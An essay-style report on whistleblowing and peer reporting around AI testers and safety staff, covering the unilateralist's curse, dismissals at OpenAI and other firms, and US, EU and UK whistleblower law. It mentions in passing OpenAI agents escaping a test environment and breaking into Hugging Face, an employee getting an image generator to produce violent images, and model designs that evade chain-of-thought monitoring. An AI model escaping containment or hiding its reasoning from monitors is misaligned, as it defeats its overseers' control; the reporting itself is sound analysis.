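Many people know the secret, and the least cautious of them decides whether it gets out. This is the usual reply to a tester who accepts the points above but still thinks one careful conversation does no harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. Some will overestimate its value, and the action happens if even one of them goes ahead.

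Suppose 30 testers know about an unreleased model, and telling outsiders would do more harm than good. Each tester independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to tell them. The chance that all 30 keep quiet is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so there is about a 96% chance that at least one talks. In general, if *N* people each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if no tester is selfish or unusually careless.

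This result depends heavily on the assumption that testers act independently. Testers who use the same Slack channel and read the same instructions will tend to make the same mistakes. If all 30 always erred together, the chance of a disclosure would be only 10%. The result also depends on how many people might act. Labenz thought that about half of his team of roughly 30 were engaged, and for 15 independent people the chance is 79%.

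The same arithmetic applies to peer reports. Suppose a tester is about to take a concern to the board, which would do good. If 30 colleagues hear of it and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly deciding to report the tester, the chance that at least one does is again about 96%. With ten colleagues, it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling", because one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto.

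A large team is therefore prone both to leaking secrets it should keep and to reporting colleagues it should leave alone. People who cite the curse may notice only the first mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the idea, observes that people often bring it up when they want to stop someone else from doing something.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone, such as by demanding stronger evidence. In one of their examples, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could each act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1, which is as large as the typical error in anyone's estimate. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine a vote among them and follow the likely result.

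It is better to talk to the others and share the evidence, but when the evidence is secret, sharing it may itself be the action in dispute, as Bostrom and colleagues note. Labenz had this problem when he asked outside experts whether he should tell anyone. The fellow tester could have discussed the disagreement with Labenz without revealing anything, since both already knew about GPT-4. Labenz had to work out afterwards who had reported him, so the tester evidently didn't warn him first.

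People can also defer to an existing institution. The fellow tester could say they did this by taking the matter to OpenAI's staff. But Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule may mean deferring to a biased procedure, and Labenz was criticising the staff who received the report. Labenz also deferred to an institution when he went to the board, which was less involved in the dispute.

The most serious objection concerns whistleblowers whom people now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others cleared to read the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. This change is sensible for AI companies, because their models can harm outsiders. It also makes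 the rule much less useful for stopping a disclosure, because outsiders would often want the information.

### What the colleague said, and to whom

The race concern is much stronger for some disclosures than for others, depending largely on whether the colleague revealed how to build a model, what it can do, or where its safeguards fail, and on who heard it.

| Information | Board member | Trusted expert | Regulator | Press |
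|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model | Very weak | Strong if the expert has ties to a rival | Moderate | Very strong |
| What the model can do | Very weak | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Strong until release |
| Where its safeguards fail | Very weak | Weak | Weak | Weak for racing, but misuse is a risk |

Methods are the most dangerous information to disclose because a rival can copy them. Publishing them can reach every possible rival at once and can't be undone. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works. Staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build a hydrogen bomb, but thought it more important to open nuclear policy to public scrutiny.

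News of a capability is valuable to a rival that doubts whether the capability is possible, and it loses most of that value when the company releases the model. News of a safety gap is less useful for building a competing model, but it could affect how careful rivals are. If they learn that the leader is launching with weak safeguards, they may do the same, which is the spread of bad norms that OpenAI worries about. They may also check whether their own model has the same fault.

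Misuse is a separate risk, and it can change quickly. Labenz's test for spear phishing, in which a fraudster tricks a chosen target into giving up private information, worked on GPT-4 for about a year after he reported it. He was reluctant to publicise this at first, but by November 2023 he was less worried because people could freely download other models that had no safeguards and would do the same thing.

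A company's directors are already responsible for its secrets, and telling one of them doesn't help a rival. An expert may give good advice but may also have friends at a competing laboratory. Regulators can usually keep a secret, but governments sometimes join the race, as Britain did after Rotblat spoke to his colleagues.

Labenz told a few experts, and then a director, what GPT-4 could do and that its safeguards were not keeping up. The race concern gives some reason to object to his talks with the experts, but almost none to object to his meeting with the director, who already knew that the model existed.

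### What silence costs

Secrecy also harms people, because they cannot act on a danger they have not heard about. Labenz found that a director of OpenAI had seen only a demonstration of GPT-4, and he writes that a company of a couple of hundred people could not have given such a model the attention it needed. He thinks society needs a shared understanding of what is happening in AI to make good decisions. If the fellow tester's argument applied to every listener, nobody could have told the director what the testers had found.

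Governments have the same difficulty, because officials can't require a safeguard against an ability they have never heard of. Companies can't negotiate a slower pace if each hides its progress. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements between teams could move them away from the dangerous equilibrium in their model, but teams would have to share some information before they could write such an agreement or check that others were keeping it.

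Bostrom takes the dangers of knowledge more seriously than most writers, but he also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that for many people with security clearances, secret information is "the chief source of their power". They may sincerely believe that publication would endanger the country, but they also benefit from believing it. A company worried about racing also has a commercial reason to keep its rivals ignorant, and it may not be able to tell whether it is keeping secrets for safety or for commercial advantage.

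Bostrom argues that a country with a large military lead may be unwise to increase it, because a bigger gap may make its secrets leak faster, and both sides then reach more destructive weapons sooner. By that reasoning, a company that builds a model far ahead of its rivals has already created most of the hazard, and a tester who describes the model to three people adds much less.

The race concern is a good reason to leave out technical details and choose listeners carefully. It might justify reporting a colleague who was about to publish a training method, but it is a poor reason to report a colleague for approaching the board. Whether it justifies reporting a private talk with an expert depends heavily on what the colleague said and who the expert was.

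### Ordinary reasons to report a colleague

The fellow tester may have had other motives besides or instead of the race concern. In Labenz's paraphrase, the tester warned OpenAI that Labenz was considering some sort of escalation and that the company had "better watch out". That sounds at least as much like protecting OpenAI from trouble as like preventing a race. But the tester may not have known whether Labenz would raise the matter inside or outside the company, because for a time Labenz had not decided.

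The simplest explanation is a sense of duty. People who have agreed to keep a secret may feel obliged to report a colleague who seems to be giving it away, even though a confidentiality agreement usually covers only what the signer says. Others may report a colleague out of loyalty, because they like and trust the people running the project and think it only fair to tell them what others are saying about them.

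Self-protection may be just as important. Labenz writes in his essay that he had consulted the tester who reported him. That tester knew about a possible breach of confidence and would have looked like an accomplice if OpenAI had learned of it some other way. Having a piece of information can make someone a target, which Bostrom calls the "knowing-too-much hazard". Reporting Labenz would have removed that risk at once.

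Testers also had something to lose. Labenz had heard that others were being paid for the work, and everyone on the team had early access to a system that few people had seen. He writes that such exclusive access is thrilling and that people might chase the feeling "past the point of prudence". He was talking about the people who build AI, but a tester could feel it too. If one member got the project into trouble, the company might well have become more reluctant to invite the others back.

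Rivalry is another possible motive. Labenz dominated the team's channel for a while and corrected colleagues who underrated the model. When one of them said the model was no better than GPT-3, he was sure the person was using it badly and replied with prompts that worked better. Some testers may have found this helpful and others irritating. Neither of his accounts suggests that the tester who reported him bore a grudge.

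A person can have several of these motives at once and may not know which one led them to report a colleague. Someone who fears losing access can also sincerely fear a race, and will probably mention the race when explaining why they reported.

In a 1992 paper, Trevino and Victor tested whether group members are more willing to report one another, and to approve of others who do, when the misconduct threatens the group's interests or when the group regards reporting as part of each member's role. Two studies in which people judged hypothetical scenarios gave mixed support, with different results in the two imagined settings. A later survey in a real workplace gave some support for applying the findings to actual work.

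Both conditions fit a leak from a red team, since a leak can threaten every tester's access and testers are there to report problems. They fit a weak safeguard less well, because it mostly endangers people outside the group. If Trevino and Victor's hypotheses hold in this setting, testers will be more willing to report a colleague who talks about a dangerous model than one who lets such a model through. This prediction is tentative because the results were mixed and because Trevino and Victor studied responses to unethical behaviour, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether Labenz did anything wrong.

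Co-workers' attitudes also affect whether people report a colleague. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes an experiment that exposed participants to unethical behaviour while co-workers sent instant messages for or against it. When later asked whether any issues had come up, 47% of the participants reported the behaviour. David Mayer and his colleagues concluded that an ethical supervisor helps but that co-workers must also set an example. Members of a red team that openly disapproves of talking to outsiders would presumably report each other for it more often, whether or not the talking did any harm.

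A company can try to encourage reporting by requiring it, but researchers still knew little about whether such rules worked, according to *On the effectiveness of peer reporting policies* (2017). One obstacle is that people tend to dislike those who report their peers. In both of Trevino and Victor's scenario studies, participants who considered a reporter highly ethical also found that person unlikable. A reporter can avoid much of this dislike by staying unnamed, and OpenAI's staff do not seem to have told Labenz who reported him.

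## How have AI companies treated employees who raised safety concerns?

OpenAI could drop Nathan Labenz, an unpaid tester, with a video call. Removing an employee means ending a job, and companies usually give a reason. For the dismissals reported in the press between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI cited a leak, sex discrimination and the mishandling of sensitive information. It denied that safety concerns had led to the dismissals, and most of the dismissed employees have publicly disputed its reasons.

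### A security memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. In April 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which summarizes a report by The Information, the dismissals came after an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

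Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After what he describes as a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Mowshowitz calls that reply "totally absurd", but Aschenbrenner is the only source for it.

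Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal, interviewers asked him at length about his views on safety and security and about his team's loyalty to the company. He told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after checking it for sensitive material. He says this was normal at OpenAI. By his account, when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

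An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and she disputed his description of the company's security. If OpenAI did tell him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, it punished him for reporting to its own directors, even if he had also broken a rule by sharing the document. But nobody else has publicly described that conversation, and he had an interest in linking his dismissal to the memo, which reflects better on him than a leak does.

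### An objection to a product launch

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for how people may use its products. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her in January. She had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, and had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

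This dispute is harder for outsiders to judge than one about a leak. Aschenbrenner could describe the document he shared, so readers can decide whether it sounds sensitive. An allegation of discrimination depends on what happened between colleagues, and the company has good reason not to publish the details because the person who complained is entitled to privacy.

The timing is also weak evidence that Beiermeister was dismissed because of her objections. Objecting to risky products was part of her job, so a dismissal for almost any reason would probably have come soon after an objection. The same is true of most people who work on safety. Timing would be stronger evidence for an accountant who lost her job a week after making her first complaint.

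### Three researchers and an outside investigation

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the early coverage, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

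OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, and no account describes her as involved in the investigation. METR published its report in late August, about a month before the dismissals.

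All three had worked on AI safety for years. Korbak had come from Anthropic. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, then returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. When they talked to outside safety organisations, they were talking to former colleagues and collaborators. These connections made them good at the work and gave OpenAI more reason to care about what they said.

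Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page open letter to three OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. They say this work was an integral part of OpenAI until the week they were dismissed. They argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

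OpenAI responded in a post on X the next day, saying it had dismissed the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company cited a "significant breach of trust" and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

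OpenAI's explanation for parting ways with three researchers became more severe but not much more specific. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, that the researchers had violated protocols for handling such information. By 9 October, OpenAI was telling Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations. It did not say what information was involved or who had received it.

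#### Korbak and METR

Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. By his account, the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that they no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Korbak's account and the company's could still both be true. He may have had full permission to talk to METR but told it something he should not have, or used a channel the company had not approved.

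The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

A company can have a clear general rule and still leave people unsure how to apply it. For example, an investigator might ask how the agents got out of the test environment, when a full answer would reveal something about an unreleased model. A general rule might require approval before anyone shares that information, but if the investigation is urgent and the company has promised to cooperate, the technical contact may think approval has already been given. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the rule it relied on, with any secrets removed, and the date it told staff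 about the rule.

#### Balesni and the work between companies

Balesni's case also involves outsiders, but the letter connects it to a different project, in which Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving the ability to check AI models by reading their reasoning. Many models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other software can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that such checks work. A model would be harder to check if it did more of its reasoning in a form nobody could read.

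According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. This is a strong defence if the records support it, because the people above him would have known roughly what he was doing. It is weaker evidence that he had permission, because an executive can support an agreement between companies without approving each document an employee uses to negotiate it. The letter does not name anyone who approved the documents he shared.

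Balesni gave a much blunter explanation on X. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The two interests do conflict in principle, because if a less readable design made models more capable or cheaper, a company that promised not to use it would be giving up an advantage. But Balesni's explanation for the dismissals is his own view, and he did not say that anyone at OpenAI had told him this.

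#### Wang and the executive's email

Wang's case seems to have had little to do with outside organisations. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. According to the letter, she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

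If that is all that happened, dismissal was a harsh response to an error she reported herself, and it would discourage her colleagues from reporting their own. OpenAI's phrase "a pattern of misconduct" suggests the company thinks there was more. It might believe Wang opened other messages or passed something on. Or it might mean only that the three cases together formed a pattern, in which case the public can learn very little about Wang from the phrase. Email systems usually log who opened what, so OpenAI probably has better evidence about which messages Wang opened than about any other part of the dispute.

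The coverage makes it easy to miss how the three cases differ. OpenAI made one statement about all of them, and anyone who read only the first report would think that Wang had leaked documents to an auditor. "Mishandling sensitive information" can describe both deliberately telling an investigator something and clicking something by mistake.

#### Rumours inside the company

The three also denied things that OpenAI had not publicly accused them of. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the worry that it made the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues write that they were not the source, do not know who was, and had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their own work on limits between companies. They don't explain how. Presumably, a company that learns a rival has succeeded with a less readable design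 becomes less willing to promise not to use one. That would be a case where concern about the race between companies hindered safety researchers.

They had also heard a rumour among colleagues that they had shared a "board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they could not answer what they believe is a mistaken assumption. If the memo influenced the decision, OpenAI dismissed them partly over an allegation it had never put to them. If it did not, the rumour still harms their reputation among former colleagues, and OpenAI could correct it.

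It is unclear from the letter how OpenAI's investigation began. A peer report may have started it, as one did with Labenz, or the company may have been searching its records to find out who had spoken to The Information.

#### Did OpenAI punish them for raising a concern?

Whether the dismissals were retaliation depends partly on what concern the three had raised. Aschenbrenner can point to a memo, and Beiermeister to her opposition to a product. The open letter of 8 October describes three people doing work they thought the company wanted, under norms that seem to have changed. It doesn't describe a particular warning to management that OpenAI ignored and then punished.

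Wang, one of the fired researchers, wrote on X that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' allegation that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Some headlines simplified this allegation. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reported their claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for voicing concerns over AI safety.

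Korbak's explanation is that the company objected to how he dealt with METR, which supports a narrower complaint. An employee who helps an outside investigator understand a serious accident is doing something close to whistleblowing, even if the company invited the investigator in. If OpenAI dismissed him because METR learned more than executives were comfortable with, it punished him for making the audit work, but dismissing him for passing on material METR didn't need would be enforcing a reasonable rule. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

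#### What they asked OpenAI to do

Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and did not ask for their jobs back. They feared the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside auditors could see. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

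The three also urged OpenAI and other leading developers not to go ahead with changes that make models harder to monitor while safety still depends on monitoring. They had some support for this within the company. They quote a public statement by "Jakub", evidently the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that monitorability is fragile and "trending in a negative direction". So the company's leaders did not reject their warning, at least on the technical concern.

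Finally, they asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request fits their claim that the rules were unclear, although anyone who has just lost a job under a rule has a reason to call it unclear. Granting the request would take OpenAI little effort, because if the policies are already clear, the company only has to publish them.

Neither side seems to have changed its position much since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (23 October 2026) reports that OpenAI still cites violations of its information rules, while the researchers say the work was part of their jobs.

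### Google, Microsoft and a petition

The best-known earlier case is Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In late 2020, managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would work out a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's bar for publication.

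In that dispute, Google objected to the quality of Gebru's paper, not to a breach of secrecy. The dispute began with a routine internal review, which let Google stop her warning from appearing under its name before anyone had leaked anything. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024) places her case in a wider pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, which hired idealistic people to build safeguards and later sidelined them. A company can end a safety effort by cutting the team's budget or ignoring its advice, without punishing anyone for a particular report.

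Microsoft treated Shane Jones, an engineering manager, less severely. Jones told CNBC in March 2024 that he had found ways to make the company's image generator produce violent and sexual pictures. When he reported this internally, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had built the underlying model. After he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, and he did. He later wrote to members of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He still worked at Microsoft when he gave the interview.

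Unlike the OpenAI researchers, Jones could prove his point without revealing much that was secret, because the product was already on sale and anyone with an account could try his prompts. Microsoft still pressured him over the LinkedIn letter. But he kept his job, at least for a time, even though he went to the press and a regulator, which most companies would consider worse than talking to a few experts.

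Large numbers of employees have also criticised the industry's direction. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The three dismissed researchers say that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". They do not suggest that OpenAI punished people for signing. A mass letter is safer than an individual report because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people and because a general call for caution reveals no confidential information.

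Korbak and colleagues also gave evidence in OpenAI's favour, even though they had just lost their jobs and had good reason to describe the company as hostile to dissent. They wrote that until the week of their dismissal they could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts with the company's encouragement. They may have exaggerated this earlier openness to make the company's present conduct look worse, but their account is still good evidence that many concerns at OpenAI led to no reprisal.

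### What recurs

The facts that neither side disputes are fairly few, and in most of the cases they don't include the reason for the dismissal.

| Person | Not in dispute | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | He sent a security memo to the board and shared another document outside OpenAI | Whether the document was confidential, and whether the memo contributed to his dismissal |
| Beiermeister | She opposed a product launch before OpenAI dismissed her | Whether she discriminated against a colleague |
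| Korbak | He was METR's technical contact | Whether he broke a clear rule in that role |
| Balesni | He worked with outsiders on keeping models monitorable | Whether he had permission for what he shared |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | Whether her use of it was more than an accident |
| Gebru | Google asked her to withdraw a paper or remove its employees' names | Whether she resigned |
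| Jones | Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove a public letter | How well the company handled his findings |

In several of these cases, as in Labenz's removal, the company objected to who had heard the information, and the person replied that talking to such people was a normal or necessary part of the work. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. Korbak and Balesni said much the same two years later.

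They may all be right about the practice. A research organisation that shares freely at first can become more secretive as its models become more valuable, and managers may tolerate the old habits until something goes wrong. The first people to lose their jobs will feel that the rule is new, but the company can point to a confidentiality agreement they signed years earlier.

But the later researchers had more warning than Aschenbrenner did. By 2026, anyone in OpenAI's safety work could have known that the company had dismissed him over a document he sent to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document for sensitive material first, and Balesni took the same precaution. An employee's own judgement of what is sensitive evidently offers little protection if the company later disagrees.

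Contact with the board offered little protection. Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for sending it a memo. Balesni was discussing his work with board members and still lost his job. Directors may have defended one or both of them in private, or they may have looked at the evidence and agreed with management.

The employees also give much more detail than the companies. They describe meetings, documents and mistaken clicks, while the companies mostly keep to a sentence or two about trust or policy. Employers have legitimate reasons to say little, since they may expect a lawsuit, need to protect other employees' privacy, or be unable to explain why a document was sensitive without disclosing its contents. As a result, the detailed account of nearly every case comes from the person who lost the job, and readers can easily mistake that detail for proof.

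### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Well-known cases can't show how often AI companies punish employees who raise safety concerns. Reporters mostly hear about the cases that went badly, and they rarely write about an engineer who reported a fault that the team then fixed.

Suppose 1,000 employees raise safety concerns over several years and companies retaliate against 20 of them. Ten of those 20 cases become public, but only two of the other 980 do. Retaliation then appears in 10 of the 12 public cases, even though the actual rate is 2%.

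If companies instead retaliate against 400 of the 1,000, but nearly all of the 400 stay silent, the press might still report only 10 cases of retaliation, along with two of the 600 cases without it. The public would see the same 12 cases as before, though the true rate is now 40%. If *r* is the true rate, *a* the chance that a case of retaliation becomes public and *b* the chance that a case without retaliation does, the share of retaliation among public cases is *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*). Nobody knows *a* or *b* for AI companies, so nobody can calculate *r* from the public cases.

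People who have lost a job may keep quiet because they signed an exit agreement, fear losing a visa or want to work at another AI company. What the public knows about a case can therefore depend on whether the person involved speaks about it. One report made the same allegation against Izmailov and Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner later gave a detailed interview and became a well-known example of an alleged reprisal. Izmailov appears to have given no comparable account, so it is hard to say whether he had ever raised a concern.

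Some reprisals are also too small to attract attention. A manager can leave a critic out of a meeting, give an interesting project to someone else or delay a promotion, and even the critic may not be sure why. Conversely, some of the public cases may not be retaliation. A person dismissed for real misconduct can sincerely believe the company wanted to be rid of a critic, and a history of raising concerns makes the dismissal more newsworthy.

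The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Most of the dismissals described here happened at OpenAI, but that does not show that OpenAI treats its critics worse than its rivals do, because the company gets an unusual amount of press attention and its former employees have large audiences. A company that settled every dispute quietly would have a cleaner public record even if it behaved no better.

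Estimating how AI companies usually treat employees who raise safety concerns would require knowing how many people raised one, including those whose concern the company resolved, and what happened to them over the next year or two. It would also require a comparison with similar colleagues who raised none, since AI companies dismiss people for many other reasons. Companies hold most of these records. An anonymous survey of current and former staff could provide some of the remaining information, although people with a grievance might be more likely to answer it.

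Employees deciding whether to speak do not have such an estimate either, so they will judge the risk from the cases they have heard of. The October dismissals could therefore discourage reports even if retaliation at OpenAI is rare. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, but they do not say how many, and having just left the company, they were not in the best position to count.

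## Whom does the law protect, and for which reports?

No single law protects everyone who reports a danger at an AI company. Several laws might apply, and each sets conditions on who makes the report, what it is about and who receives it. A report that meets all of a law's conditions is a protected disclosure, and an employer who punishes someone for making it owes that person a remedy. If the report fails any condition, that law does not protect the person who made it, even if the report was accurate.

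The table simplifies seven laws in force in December 2026. It is not legal advice, and a real case would depend on details that the table leaves out.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 (US) | Employees of listed companies and of some of their contractors | Fraud, or breaches of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an in-house investigator | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
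| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Employees who have reported to the securities regulator | Breaches of securities law | The securities regulator | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Employees in any industry | Breaches of law | A government agency, a manager or a colleague able to investigate | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague able to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
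| Labor Law 740 (New York) | Employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Directive 2019/1937 (EU) | Workers, contractors, volunteers, trainees, directors and shareholders | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | An internal channel, an authority or, under conditions, the public | Set by each member state |
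| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Employees and other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | The employer or a regulator; others under stricter conditions | Compensation with no fixed cap |

### Laws written to protect investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Both protect people who report financial wrongdoing. Under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, or a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud.

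Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no category for dangers to public health or safety. An engineer could use it for a safety concern only by connecting the concern to investors, for example if a listed company had told shareholders that a model passed tests it had failed. When California was debating its AI law, however, the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that existing protections were enough. They claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", in a letter that appears in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025).

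The employer must also have listed shares or file reports with the SEC. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended section 806 to employees of a listed company's private contractors, though some lower courts have read the ruling narrowly. Staff at Google and Microsoft can therefore use the section, but staff at a privately held developer mostly cannot.

Dodd-Frank also covers unlisted companies, and its remedy includes twice the lost pay. *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) showed its limits. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, alleged that the company dismissed him soon after he reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior management. He had not reported them to the SEC. He had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

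The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers, all nine justices agreed that this definition applies to the act's remedy for retaliation, and that Somers could not use the remedy because he had reported only inside the company. The Court added that a person who reports both to the SEC and to a manager can use it even if the employer retaliates because of the internal report.

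The ruling gives employees a reason to report outside the company first. An employee can use Dodd-Frank if she writes to the SEC before telling her manager, but not if she tells only her manager, trusting him to fix the problem. An employee of a private AI developer who tells only the board about a fraud on investors may have no claim under either federal law and would have to rely on state law.

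### The general laws of California and New York

California Labor Code 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that a state or federal law, or a local rule, has been broken and report it. The report can go to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It is protected even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, as it is for a red teamer. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation.

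The section has two large gaps for AI safety, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It does not cover contractors, whom developers often hire as red teamers and evaluators, and it protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law.

Some workers whom AI companies treat as contractors may still be protected, because California doesn't let companies decide who is an employee. Its Labor Code presumes that anyone who provides services for pay is an employee unless the company proves that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The rule has many exceptions, but an AI developer might find it hard to show that testing AI models is outside its usual business. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*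 (2025) advises developers to check their contractors' practices too, because the state defines employment broadly.

New York Labor Law 740 protects more people and more kinds of reports. Since 2022 it has covered individual independent contractors, and it protects a report of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if no one has broken a law. The danger can be to a single person. The report can go to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes members of Congress and state legislators. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious or another exception applies.

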